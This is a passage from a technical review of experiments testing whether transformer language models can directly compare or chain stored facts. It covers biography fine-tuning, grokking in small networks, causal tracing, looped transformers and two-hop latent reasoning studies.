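Repeating the experiment with a Llama-style network of the same size gave a less clear result. Its score on majors also stayed low, at 54.6% without recall practice and 55.6% with it. But recall practice raised its score on months from 64.3% to 82.9%. So recall practice can help when there are few possible values, and the month score depends a good deal on the network and how it was trained.

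### Whether the weakness is inherent

Allen-Zhu and Li claim that these weaknesses are "inherent to language models" and that even sufficiently large, adequately trained models cannot efficiently use stored knowledge in this way. The conference version of their paper (2025) in one place suggests more cautiously that the limitations "may be inherent and universal" and not easily overcome by scaling. It also reports that individual examples of failure persisted in released models up to Claude 3.7.

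The experiments show that direct comparison is inefficient. It needs far more data than the task should require, and the problem becomes severe when there are many possible values. The experiments do not show that a language model is unable to do it, since the score on months reached 88.6% and the score on majors was still rising at the largest number of people tested.

One possible objection is that the method of fine-tuning limited what the models could learn. Allen-Zhu and Li used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices A and B, so that the new matrix is

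W′ = W + αAB,

where α is a constant. In the smaller model, a full attention matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 numbers, while a rank-16 update has only 2 × 768 × 16 = 24,576. They applied such updates to the matrices that control where attention looks and what it carries forward, along with a rank-128 update to the matrix that represents the tokens. The feed-forward layers, which process the information at each position after attention has gathered it, did not change. The models may therefore have had little room to build a new calculation for comparing two values.

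Allen-Zhu and Li report that full fine-tuning did even worse than low-rank fine-tuning, but they give no figures for comparisons. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) uses both low-rank and full fine-tuning to measure the gap between stating new facts and using them, so the question also arises with full fine-tuning. Low-rank updates are probably not the main cause, although a full set of comparison scores for both methods would settle the matter.

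The models' size and pretraining are a more serious limitation. Even the larger one was several times smaller than Curie, and all of them were pretrained only on biographies. In the restaurant experiment, Curie scored 75% on held-out restaurants after training on comparisons and decisions about only 72 others. It had already learned how numbers are ordered, there were only a few price levels, and the minimum gaps made the comparisons easier. Even so, the result suggests that the amount of data needed for the biographies is not the same for every language model.

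### Learning to compare during pretraining

All the biography comparisons came in fine-tuning, after the models had stored their facts. Two later parts of the same series give more weight to this timing. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) calls manipulating stored knowledge "a skill that must be learned during pretraining". Part 4.2 (2026) argues that a skill missing at the end of pretraining can be hard to add later. These claims are narrower than one about language models in general, because they allow that a model could learn to use its facts directly if it were trained to do so early enough.

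Allen-Zhu and Li could have tested this by mixing comparison questions into the biographies from the start, but they report no such experiment. They did mix in questions about single facts, which helped a great deal, and inverse search questions, which did not help.

The closest evidence comes from Chan and colleagues, whose small models had the same number of layers and width as the smaller biography model. They trained each model on 1.1 billion tokens and varied the share that came from sentences comparing countries. At 0% or 0.01%, the model never learned to compare countries and ended up choosing by the order of the names. It began to choose by true area after about 2,500 training steps at 0.1%, and within the first 1,000 steps at 1%. Learning was also faster when the text mentioned different countries about equally often.

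A network of this size can therefore answer comparisons directly, even with more than 200 countries to rank. But the result does not refute Allen-Zhu and Li's finding, because every country appeared in the training comparisons and the model could have relied on learned ranks. It does show that comparing two ranks is unlikely to be the main obstacle in the biography experiment. The harder step is getting from a person's name to the rank of their major when no training comparison has connected that major with that person.

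Larger models can also learn to compare entities from ordinary text, without added comparison sentences. The released OLMo-2 13B model began to compare countries by area after about 1 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the 32B version after about 400 billion. The 1B and 7B versions never did. Scale helped here, contrary to the suggestion that it would not, though again nobody had held the countries out of comparisons.

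### Networks that reuse their layers

Some researchers have changed the network itself, using a looped transformer that sends the signal through the same layers several times before it predicts the next token. This adds steps of computation without adding weights, and a fact stored in those layers is available on every pass.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained such networks from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and on two-hop questions built from 95% of them. A four-layer network that ran its layers once failed on questions built from the other 5%, but one that ran them two or more times learned to answer those questions. An ordinary eight-layer network failed too, although it does as much computation as two passes through four layers.

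Comparisons may not improve in the same way. Reusing the layers lets a network look up a second fact after it has found the bridge entity, but the two lookups in a comparison don't have to happen in order. Looping might still help by giving the network more steps to compare the values after retrieving them.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) is closer to the biography experiments. It used similar biographies to measure how much looped networks could store, and found about 2 bits per weight with or without looping. It then tested the use of stored knowledge with the arithmetic task from Part 4.1. The network had to directly give the result of a long expression of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23 (keeping only the remainder after division by 23).

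On expressions with 24 operations, the longest tested, a two-layer network scored 7.5% when it used its layers once and 78.0% when it used them six times. An ordinary 12-layer network, which does as much computation as the six-pass network but has six times as many layers of weights, scored 34.8%. Looping therefore made these networks much better at using what they had stored, but didn't let them store more.

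The stored knowledge in this task is a small set of arithmetic rules that the network uses throughout training, whereas a held-out person's major is a single fact that the network has never used in a calculation. Neither study of looped networks tested comparisons between people in the biographies, so it is unknown whether looping would raise the 53.9% score on majors.

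## Comparing and chaining facts in small transformers trained from scratch

Wang and colleagues trained a network slightly smaller than the smaller biography model. Answering directly, it could compare values that had never appeared in a training comparison, which the biography models mostly failed to do. The same kind of network never learned to chain facts it had seen only on their own, even after 2 million training steps. Wang and colleagues traced the difference to where in the network the facts for each task are looked up.

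### The two tasks

Both tasks use short sequences of made-up tokens instead of ordinary sentences. Each entity, attribute, relation and value is a single token, and an eight-layer transformer has to predict the last token of each sequence.

In the comparison task, a basic fact consists of an entity, an attribute and a value. A derived fact consists of an attribute, two entities and one of three answers (for age, "younger", "contemporary" or "older"). In the chaining task, a basic fact links two entities by a relation, as in "Barack, wife, Michelle". A derived fact joins two links and leaves out the bridge entity, as in "Barack, wife, born in, 1964", which omits Michelle. The table gives the figures for each task.

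| | Comparison | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Attributes or relations | 20 attributes, each with 20 ordered values | 200 relations, 20 of them for each entity |
| Basic facts | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Basic facts held out of all derived facts | 2,000 (10%) | 2,000 (5%) |
| Derived facts in training (main run) | 129,600 | 273,600 |

Training included every basic fact, but only some of them, the familiar facts, were also used to build derived facts for training. The rest, the held-out facts, appeared only in their basic form. Wang and colleagues then tested the network on new derived facts, built either from familiar facts alone or from held-out facts alone.

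The training comparisons covered less than 1% of the roughly 16 million possible with the familiar facts, while the chained facts covered about 38% of the 722,000 possible ones. Because the values were random, two entities tied 5% of the time, and a network that always answered "older" would get 47.5% of comparisons right.

The comparison task held out individual facts rather than whole entities. On average, an entity had 2 of its 20 values held out and appeared in training comparisons on the other 18 attributes. This is easier than the test with restaurants or biographies, because the network practised comparing every entity on some attributes. But no training comparison gave any information about an entity's rank on a held-out attribute, so the network had to use the stored value to do well.

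### Generalisation long after the training data is learned

The network learned both tasks by grokking, which means it began to generalise only long after it had fit the training data perfectly. Power and colleagues first described grokking in 2022, in networks trained on small algorithmic tasks.

In the chaining task, after about 14,000 steps of 512 examples each, or about 23 passes through the data, the network got over 99% of its training examples right. Up to then, its accuracy on new questions about familiar facts had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,100 passes. Accuracy on questions about held-out facts stayed at zero.

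The comparison task also needed this extended training, but there the network learned to handle the held-out facts as well.

The network generalised faster when training included more derived facts for each familiar basic fact. Wang and colleagues call this ratio φ, and it was 7.2 in the main runs. With φ = 18, which puts about 95% of all possible chained facts into training, the network correctly answered 96.7% of new questions about familiar facts before it had finished fitting the training data. Comparisons showed the same pattern at ratios from 3.6 to 12.6. More derived facts did not help with held-out chaining, where accuracy stayed at zero at every ratio.

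Wang and colleagues conclude that the mix of data matters more than the amount, whereas earlier explanations of grokking held that a network needs a critical amount of data. When they varied the number of entities in the chaining task while keeping φ at 9, the network needed about the same number of passes each time. Larger networks needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same way. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, applied the idea to real-world facts. They added synthetic data because ordinary collections of facts contain too few derived ones.

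### Two ways of examining the network

After each layer, a transformer has a hidden state for every token in the sequence, which is a list of numbers (768 in this network). Normally, only the state after the last layer is converted into scores for the possible next tokens. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a state h from an earlier layer:

scores = W · norm(h),

where norm is the network's final rescaling step and W is its output matrix. If "Michelle" gets the highest score at the word "wife" halfway through the network, the state there probably contains information about Michelle. That doesn't show that the network uses this information to reach its answer.

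Causal tracing tests whether it does. For the question "Barack, wife, born in", the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network normally and record its hidden states and its answer, 1964.
2. Run it again with one token changed, for instance with "mother" instead of "wife", so that the answer changes. Record the hidden states again.
3. Repeat the normal run, but replace one hidden state with the corresponding state from the altered run, and see whether the answer changes.

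The share of examples in which the answer changes measures how strongly it depends on that state. Wang and colleagues used 300 training examples and repeated the measurements at different points in training, which let them see how the network's method changed during grokking.

### Chaining needs two lookups in different layers

After grokking, the chaining network worked in two stages. By layer 5, the state at "wife" contained the bridge entity, Michelle, and the state at "born in" contained only the relation. The layers above then combined the two to look up the year.

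When grokking began, the bridge entity was already readable from the layer 5 state, but replacing that state had little effect on the answer. The effect grew steadily during grokking. This suggests that the network first memorised the answer to each training question as a whole, and only later learned to look up the second fact from the bridge entity. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) reproduced this two-stage arrangement.

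With held-out facts, the states at layer 5 still encoded the correct bridge entity and relation, but the upper layers could not supply the answer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to each layer having its own weights, which means the upper layers cannot use a fact stored only in the lower ones. The upper layers need their own copy of any fact used as a second step, and training encourages the network to form that copy only if the fact appears as a second step in some training question. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found a matching asymmetry in behaviour, with held-out facts working as the first step of a chain but not as the second.

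### Comparison needs only one set of layers

Each comparison gave the network an attribute and two entities. By layer 5, the state at each entity contained that entity's value for the attribute. The state at the attribute contained the three possible answers, such as "younger", "contemporary" and "older". The upper layers compared the two values and selected an answer.

Causal tracing showed that the state at the second entity did not depend on which entity came before it, so the model could look up both entities' values in parallel. Both lookups could use a single store of facts in the lower layers, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position within a layer.

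This explains why the network can use held-out facts in comparisons. The training data included these facts in their basic form, so the network stored them in the lower layers with all the others, and it retrieves the values for every comparison from there. The upper layers compare the two values regardless of which entities they came from, so a rule learned from familiar facts also applies to held-out ones without further training.

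### Counting what the network must store

Wang and colleagues also explain why the network eventually stops relying on memorised answers. In the chaining task, memorising everything means storing all the basic facts and all the derived facts in training:

40,000 + 7.2 × 38,000 = 313,600.

Kohli and colleagues, who used the same setup for their looped networks, also report 273,600 derived facts. The general method needs at most two copies of each basic fact, or 80,000 items, so it is about a quarter of the size. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours the more compact solution, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that stronger weight decay made grokking faster.

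The difference between memorisation and the general method grows with φ. At φ = 18, memorisation requires 724,000 items, while the general method still requires at most 80,000. Adding entities at a fixed ratio increases both totals in proportion, which fits the finding that the amount of data made little difference.

The general method can be slightly smaller still. The 2,000 held-out facts never appear as a second step in training, so the network can leave them out of the upper layers and store 78,000 items. But it would need those upper-layer copies to answer the held-out questions. The pressure towards a compact solution produces generalisation over familiar facts, but it does not push the network to extend the method to the held-out ones.

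For comparisons, the same count gives 149,600 items for memorisation and about 20,000 for the general method, plus a rule for ordering 20 values. Counting items overstates the saving, because the answer to a comparison carries less information (about 1.2 bits) than a value does (log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits). Memorisation needs 7.5 times as much storage as the general method when measured in items, but only about 2.9 times as much in bits. This time, the general method includes the held-out facts, because it uses only one copy of each fact.

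*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) makes a similar argument about duplicate storage. The most efficient way to answer a two-hop question is to learn one function for looking up facts and apply it twice. An ordinary transformer cannot return to its earlier layers, so it may have to learn the function again in later ones.

If separate storage is the obstacle, sharing weights between the lower and upper layers should remove it. When Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers the same weights as the first four, the network learned to chain held-out facts, though much more slowly than familiar ones. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got ordinary transformers to chain held-out facts on a smaller set of facts by also presenting every basic fact in the position of a second step.

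These results support the storage explanation for small networks trained from scratch, but that explanation may not be enough for larger pretrained models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned a model so that the first fact of each chain was stored in earlier layers than the second, and the model still could not combine the two facts.

### Comparing values that training never states

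Wang and colleagues also made a harder version of the comparison task, in which the network never saw the held-out values and had to infer them from comparisons with other entities.

Suppose the training data gives Carl's age as 12 and Dora's as 9, on a scale of 1 to 20, but never gives Ana's or Ben's. It also includes the facts that Ana is older than Carl and that Ben is younger than Dora. Ana must therefore be older than Ben. To answer whether she is, the network has to connect Ana and Ben through Carl and Dora, whom the question doesn't name.

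The training data contained 18,000 stated values, about 437,000 comparisons between entities with known values, and 108,000 comparisons between an entity with a known value and one without. The test used only pairs in which neither entity had a known value, and the three answers were equally common. After grokking, the network scored 99.3%, against 33.3% for guessing.

This test differs from the main one because each entity with a missing value appeared in about 54 training comparisons on the attribute in question, so the network could have learned its rank without knowing its value. But when Wang and colleagues asked for the missing values directly, the network gave most of them correctly, using the same internal method as in the simpler task. Ties probably made this easier, because a tie with an entity whose value is known reveals the missing value exactly. If 5% of comparisons are ties,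 about 94% of these entities will have at least one such tie.

Two leading chatbots of 2024, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored between 11.3% and 37.3% on the same questions with the facts in their prompts. Those models are long out of date, and their scores don't show what current models can do. The small network had also trained on these facts at length, whereas the chatbots had to search through thousands of statements when answering.

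The network's ability to fill in missing values has limits. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, built an arithmetic task in which a network learns, for example, that X is 5, that Y is 3 and that X plus Y equals Z. To work out Z, it has to attach the sum to Z's name, which requires a reversal. Ordinary transformers failed even when the task needed only one such step.

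### Why the biography experiments came out differently

Wang and colleagues' result contradicts the strongest version of Allen-Zhu and Li's claim, that language models are inherently poor at direct comparison. A small transformer of standard design can compare stored values directly, including values it has never used in a comparison. Yet Allen-Zhu and Li's biography models compared majors barely better than chance. The two experiments differ in at least eight ways.

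| Difference | Wang and colleagues | Allen-Zhu and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Order of training | Facts and comparisons together | Biographies first, comparisons afterwards |
| Weights changed by training on comparisons | All | Low-rank updates to some attention matrices and the token matrix |
| Length of training on comparisons | Far past a perfect fit, at 512 examples per step | 50,000 steps of 48 examples |
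| Weight decay during that training | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Comparisons per basic fact | 3.6 to 12.6 | Up to about 48 |
| Possible values | 20 | 12 months, 28 days or 100 majors |
| Tokens | One for each entity and value | Several for a name, one for a month or day |
| Held out | Facts | People |

**Order of training.** Nobody seems to have compared training the same model on facts and comparisons together with training it on the facts first. The order could plausibly matter, because a network that learns both together has to make each value available early enough for later layers to compare it with another. A network trained only to reproduce biographies doesn't need a value until it is about to write it, so the value might become available too late for those layers to use.

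Indirect evidence is mixed. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) found that a model trained on biographies and questions together represents a person similarly in both internally, which makes it easier to recall facts about people who appeared in no training question. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, mixed two-hop statements about some people into biography pretraining. After fine-tuning, their GPT-2 model correctly answered up to 76% of new two-hop questions about those people, but only 1% to 2% of those about people who had appeared in no such statement. Joint training was therefore not enough for chaining, as Wang and colleagues' account would predict, but it might still be enough for comparisons.

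Sequential training does not always fail either. Bursztyn and colleagues taught Curie the restaurant facts before the comparisons, and it still got 75% of comparisons between held-out restaurants right. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite order by teaching 2,000 new facts to layer-sharing networks that could already chain facts. The networks could use a new fact as the first step of a chain almost at once, but not as the second. Both lookups in a comparison resemble a first step, so a network that had already learned to compare might be able to use facts taught later.

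Wang and colleagues showed that their networks needed very long training and that weight decay changed how long, though they tested weight decay only on chaining. The biography fine-tuning used about 2.4 million examples, whereas the chaining network saw about 7 million before it fitted its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could fit the answers about their training people, so they may have stopped just as grokking would have begun. Running the same fine-tuning for 50 times as long would test this.

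Small transformers don't always need long training to learn comparisons. Chan and colleagues' models learned to compare countries early in training when their training text included enough comparisons, though none of the countries was held out.

**Ratio of derived to basic facts.** This difference is the best tested, at least in Wang and colleagues' own setup, where a higher ratio made both tasks quicker to learn. It probably can't explain the biography result by itself. With 50,000 training people, 2.4 million comparisons amount to 48 per person if every comparison uses a new pair, which is well above the ratios that worked for Wang and colleagues. But if the fine-tuning repeated a small set of pairs, the effective ratio would be much lower and the answers would be easier to memorise.

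**Single-token names and values.** Wang and colleagues tried two-token names in the chaining task, with each token shared by up to 40 entities. Sharing each token among more entities delayed generalisation to new questions about familiar facts but never prevented it. They did not report this test for the comparison task.

For other skills, the number of tokens in each entity's name can determine whether a network succeeds. Wang and Sun trained transformers to reverse facts about up to 100,000 entities. With one token per entity, the networks achieved a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer) as high as 0.975, where 1 is perfect. With two-token names, accuracy was 0.0%. Wang and Sun argue that a network represents an entity differently when reading its name than when producing it, and that learning about one entity disturbs others with similar names.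 The difference between reading and producing names should matter less for comparison, which only requires the network to read them.

Using single-token values does not guarantee that a model can compare them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiment, days of the month were single tokens, just as months were. When their smaller model had to answer directly which of two people was born on a later day of the month, it scored 56.7%, against a chance level of 51.8%, even though it recalled 82.3% of the days when asked for them alone.

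**Number of values.** The biography models did worse on attributes with more possible values. Wang and colleagues' task has 20 values, which is more than months and fewer than days. The number of values may therefore explain much of why majors were so difficult, but it probably doesn't explain why the models also did so badly on days.

Wang and colleagues' network had compared every entity on other attributes, so it could have learned to look up each entity's token when making a comparison. The biography models had no such practice with held-out people. The low-rank updates are probably not the main cause of the difference in results, since full fine-tuning did no better, but Allen-Zhu and Li tried both only after pretraining on biographies alone.

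The order and length of training seem the most likely causes, since they affect whether a network replaces memorised answers with a general method. An experiment could test this by mixing comparisons between half of the people into the biographies from the start, training all the weights long after the model fits the training data perfectly, and then testing the model on comparisons between the other half. Repeating it with the biographies first would separate the effect of order from the effect of length.

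## Training experiments on questions that chain two facts

Wang and colleagues' small transformers could compare held-out facts but could not chain them. Other researchers have since run the chaining test with released models, invented biographies and other network designs. When an ordinary transformer has to answer directly, it almost always fails on entities that appeared in no two-hop question during training. Certain changes to the training data can make it succeed, and networks that reuse their layers can succeed without those changes.

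### Invented facts in released models

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned four released models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about married couples. For example, one fact is that Russ is married to Hay, and another is that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

They wrote 693 such pairs. For 450 of them, the training data also contained the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with written reasoning. For the other 243, it contained only the two facts, in separate examples. Each question appeared in 30 wordings, which gave 68,580 examples in total.

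The models recalled the single facts perfectly, and they did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out the spouse's name first. When they answered directly, their accuracy was no better than chance, which is close to zero because there are many possible cities. Throughout training, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had about the same loss on the correct cities as on cities shuffled among the questions, so even their probabilities showed no sign of the right answer.

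The order in which the layers store the two facts cannot be the whole explanation. If the order were random, the marriage would come before the birthplace in about half of the pairs, and the model should get roughly those questions right. Balesni and colleagues also tried to teach Llama the first step directly, by adding a training penalty that pushed its internal state after layer 10 (of 32) towards the spouse's name. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for the held-out ones, and its direct answers did not improve. Another form of supervision might work better. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained models on a different kind of intermediate state and came close to the accuracy of written reasoning on two-hop questions.

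This fine-tuning was also much lighter than the training that makes small transformers generalise. It used one pass through the data, no weight decay, and one two-hop fact for every two single facts. But more two-hop examples might not have been enough, because they did not help Wang and colleagues' ordinary transformers with held-out chains.

### One natural fact, or two facts in one document

Balesni and colleagues got a different result when only one of the two facts was invented. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 17 sets of about 20 facts each, linking fictional people to real things, such as a person's favourite programming language. They then asked the model two-hop questions about those real things, such as who created that person's favourite language. The fine-tuning data contained no two-hop questions.

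The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing anything first. Perfect chaining would have given about 65%, so the model combined the facts in roughly three out of ten cases where it knew both. Accuracy varied widely between kinds of question, but the result is still good evidence that a released model can chain separately learned facts, because nothing in pretraining could have linked a fictional person to the creator of Scala.

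Balesni and colleagues suggest that the fully invented facts fail because the bridge entity has two roles. The model learns to produce the word "Hay" when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but it reads "Hay" when it learns where Hay was born. To answer directly, the model has to use the internal state it built for producing the name as if it had just read the name. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back. This explanation does not show why a programming language such as Scala can serve as the bridge, unless pretraining has already made the two roles compatible for familiar names.

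Llama could also combine two invented facts when they appeared together. In one version of the experiment, every training document contained both facts about a couple, with the marriage first. Llama then answered some held-out questions directly. It also answered some without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts about ten other couples.

Success with shared documents is weaker evidence of chaining than success with natural facts, because a model could learn that Russ and Showing occur close together without using the marriage. Adding sentences about the couple's heights and hobbies made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding ten reduced it to chance, although the loss stayed slightly better than chance. With three other couples in the document, a model that remembered only which cities were in it would guess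 correctly a quarter of the time. Balesni and colleagues did not report how often the model chose another city from the same document. That figure would help to distinguish chaining from this kind of association.

### Biographies with friends and enemies

Fine-tuning might come too late for a model to learn how to chain facts. Karmim and colleagues tested this by including two-hop statements in the pretraining data. They invented 100,000 people in the style of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies and gave each person one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two groups of 50,000 and chose each person's friend and enemy from the same group, so that no chain could cross between groups.

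Each person in both groups had five reworded and shuffled biographies, but only the first group appeared in two-hop statements, which made up 70% of the training text in most versions. After pretraining, Karmim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the first group. The table gives its accuracy on the remaining quarter (the exposed people) and on the second group (the held-out people).

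| Two-hop statements in pretraining | Two-hop questions, exposed people | Two-hop questions, held-out people | Single facts, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences that name the friend or enemy | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Sentences that leave the name out | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as structured records | 76% | 1% | 82% |

Poor recall explains some errors about held-out people, since the two-hop statements left less room for their biographies. But even when the model could recall both facts separately, it got none of the two-hop questions about held-out people right in any of the nine formats tested. Larger models, tested up to 774 million weights, did no better, and a Llama-style network showed the same pattern.

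The 76% for exposed people probably overstates how well the model could chain facts. Pretraining included statements such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", so the model could answer a question about the friend's birth city by recalling and rewording that statement. Sentences that name the friend contain the same information but connect Marcus to Ashford only through the friend's name, and their failure supports this reading. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the training built associations for particular people instead of a reusable rule.

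They also conclude that a model must see an entity in two-hop contexts during pretraining before it can chain facts about that entity. Their results support this for ordinary transformers trained on ordinary biographies, but do not show that it holds for every network or every way of presenting a fact.

### Which of the two facts has to be familiar

Either step of a two-hop question can use a held-out fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested all four combinations on Wang and colleagues' chaining task. The table shows the results for an ordinary network and for one that shares weights between its lower and upper layers. The example question is when Barack's wife was born.

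| Barack's wife is Michelle | Michelle was born in 1964 | Ordinary network | Shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 100% | 100% |
| Held out | Familiar | Over 80% | 97% |
| Familiar | Held out | About 0% | 97% |
| Held out | Held out | About 0% | 84% |

The ordinary network could therefore use a held-out fact to find Michelle, but not to get from Michelle to 1964. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* had found the same asymmetry. Zhang and colleagues add an explanation based on what the upper layers are trained to do.

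When the network trains on Michelle's birth year as a single fact, its lower layers find 1964 and its upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find Michelle instead, and the upper layers must get from her to 1964, which they were never trained to do for a held-out fact. Two measurements fit this account. A linear function could predict the network's final state from its state after layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but less well for two-hop questions. Stopping the top three layers from attending to the earlier token barely affected accuracy on single facts but reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero.

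The researchers also studied why held-out facts work in the first step. They took the state that represented Michelle in a two-hop question and replaced it with a state from another fact that leads to Michelle. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the network still answered correctly, so it now represented Michelle in much the same way whichever fact led to her. This change came sooner for states from familiar facts than from held-out ones. In both cases, accuracy on the matching two-hop questions rose at about the time the change occurred.

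If the upper layers are undertrained, training them further should help. Zhang and colleagues trained those layers on the held-out facts, supplied as internal states instead of words, without any new two-hop examples. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had previously answered incorrectly.

### Putting the fact where the second step needs it

Venuto and Venuto gave the upper layers this practice by changing only the training text. In the sequence "Barack, wife, born in", the network identifies Barack's wife as Michelle at the second position, at the word "wife", but in the single fact "Michelle, born in, 1964", Michelle is at the first position. They added a second copy of every fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moves Michelle to the second position.

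The main experiment used 200 entities, 20 relations and an ordinary eight-layer transformer. The transformer eventually answered all the held-out two-hop questions, although no held-out fact appeared in a two-hop example. With the original training data, its accuracy stayed near zero.

Three variations show what the method depends on:

- When only the held-out facts had a shifted copy, the network failed on held-out chains. The familiar facts needed one too, presumably because they connect the shifted form to the two-hop examples.
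- When only some of the held-out facts had a shifted copy, accuracy on held-out chains improved only partly.
- When the training data had no two-hop examples, the network could not chain even the familiar facts.

On Wang and colleagues' full-sized task, the method worked more slowly and had not reached full accuracy when training ended. Adding shifted copies of only some held-out facts did not help on this task. The method also relies on fixed positions, which ordinary sentences do not have. Even so, it clearly shows that ordinary transformers can chain held-out facts.

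### Looped transformers

A looped transformer gets the same benefit from its design, because its second pass can look up Michelle's birth year with the same weights that were trained on it as a single fact. In Kohli and colleagues' experiment, the network first memorised the training data, then answered new questions about familiar facts, and only much later answered questions about held-out facts. A network with two passes needed about 7,000 rounds of training to reach this last stage, while one with four passes needed about 2,000 and took less time overall.

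Zhang and colleagues' network with shared layers is a simple two-pass version of this design. It also worked on sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, where it scored 66% when both facts were held out. The 84% in the table may depend on the network's size, since Zhang and colleagues report about 60% for the same test elsewhere, and accuracy rose with the number of layers.

Looping does not always work this well. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a harder split, with two separate sets of 500 entities and 5,000 facts about each set. The training data included all 10,000 facts, but two-hop questions about only the first set. A looped network scored 71.1% on new questions about the first set and 8.3% on questions about the second.

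The first pass identified the bridge entity with near certainty in both sets, so it did not cause the failure. Fu and colleagues found that the internal state for Michelle, for example, was quite different from the vector that the network uses when it reads the word "Michelle", with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction). The second pass had learned its facts from words, so this unfamiliar input may have prevented it from retrieving the right fact.

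To test this, they changed the state h between the two passes without any further training. They mixed in e, the vector of the word that the first pass considered most likely:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αe.

Accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α = 0.1, and came close to 100% with α near 0.5. This is strong evidence that the network had stored everything it needed and that the form of the intermediate result was the obstacle. It also fits Balesni and colleagues' suggestion that a name works differently as an output than as an input. Fu and colleagues then built DiscoLoop, a network that adds such a vector after each pass, and report near-perfect accuracy.

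The results for plain looped networks still differ widely between studies.

| Study | Held-out facts | Two-hop examples per familiar fact | Accuracy with both facts held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 5% | 7.2 | 84% |
| Fu and colleagues | 50%, about separate entities | 2 | 8.3% |
| Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* | 50%, about separate entities | 2 | At most 1.2% |
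| Zhang and Chen | 50%, about separate entities | 4 | At most 7.2% |

The number of two-hop examples is a likely reason, since it also affected how fast ordinary transformers learned to chain familiar facts. How the entities were separated may also matter. With 5% of facts held out at random, almost every entity still appears in some two-hop example, whereas in the other two studies the network had never used any held-out entity as a bridge. Training length differed too. Kohli and colleagues' network with two passes was trained on about 2.2 billion examples before it could chain held-out facts, while Fu and colleagues' was trained on 60 million. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

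### Training on every token

Most controlled studies of chaining train the network to predict only the answer, but language models train on every token, including many that can't be predicted from the preceding words. After "Barack's wife's", for example, the next word could be any relation Michelle has. Zhang and Chen tested whether training on every token affects chaining. They rewrote Fu and colleagues' task as short sentences and trained each network both ways.

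An ordinary eight-layer transformer, a plain looped one and DiscoLoop all scored 1.2% or less on held-out chains, however they were trained. Zhang and Chen therefore designed a family of looped networks called Baton. After the first pass, a Baton network converts its prediction of the bridge entity into the vector for that entity's name and puts it in a separate slot. The second pass can read the slot as if the name had been in the text.

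| Network | Answers only: highest score | Answers only: final score | Every token: highest score | Every token: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |

The scores are averages over four to six runs. When trained on answers only, Baton-H and Baton-Q₀ answered held-out chains almost perfectly. When trained on every token, Baton-H never learned to answer them. Its slot takes the network's prediction from the position just after "Barack's wife", and training on every token makes that position predict the next relation instead of Michelle. Removing this one training target raised Baton-H's highest score from 0% to 93%, though the score later fell to 6%.

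Baton-Q₀ avoids the conflict by computing the bridge entity in a separate state that has no word to predict. It learned to chain held-out facts even when trained on every token, but then partly lost the ability. Its final scores ranged from 14% to 86%.

Zhang and Chen looked for the cause by splitting the training signal. Let q be the network's predicted probabilities for the next token, and let e_y put all the probability on the token y that actually comes next. The difference q − e_y determines how training changes the output, and it has three parts:

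q − e_y = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − e_y).

p_train is how often each token follows the preceding words in the training set. The reference p_ref treats all entities alike, so each of Michelle's relations is equally likely to come next. The middle part rewards memorising which relations happened to appear in training, and the last part is the randomness of individual examples.

Removing both of these parts raised the average peak score from 78% to 93%, but the final score was still only 58%. With this smoother signal, the score did not decline when the network no longer had to predict the second relation in each two-hop sentence ("born in", after "Barack's wife's"), and all six runs finished at 99% or better. With ordinary training targets, removing that prediction helped less, and the final score averaged 61%.

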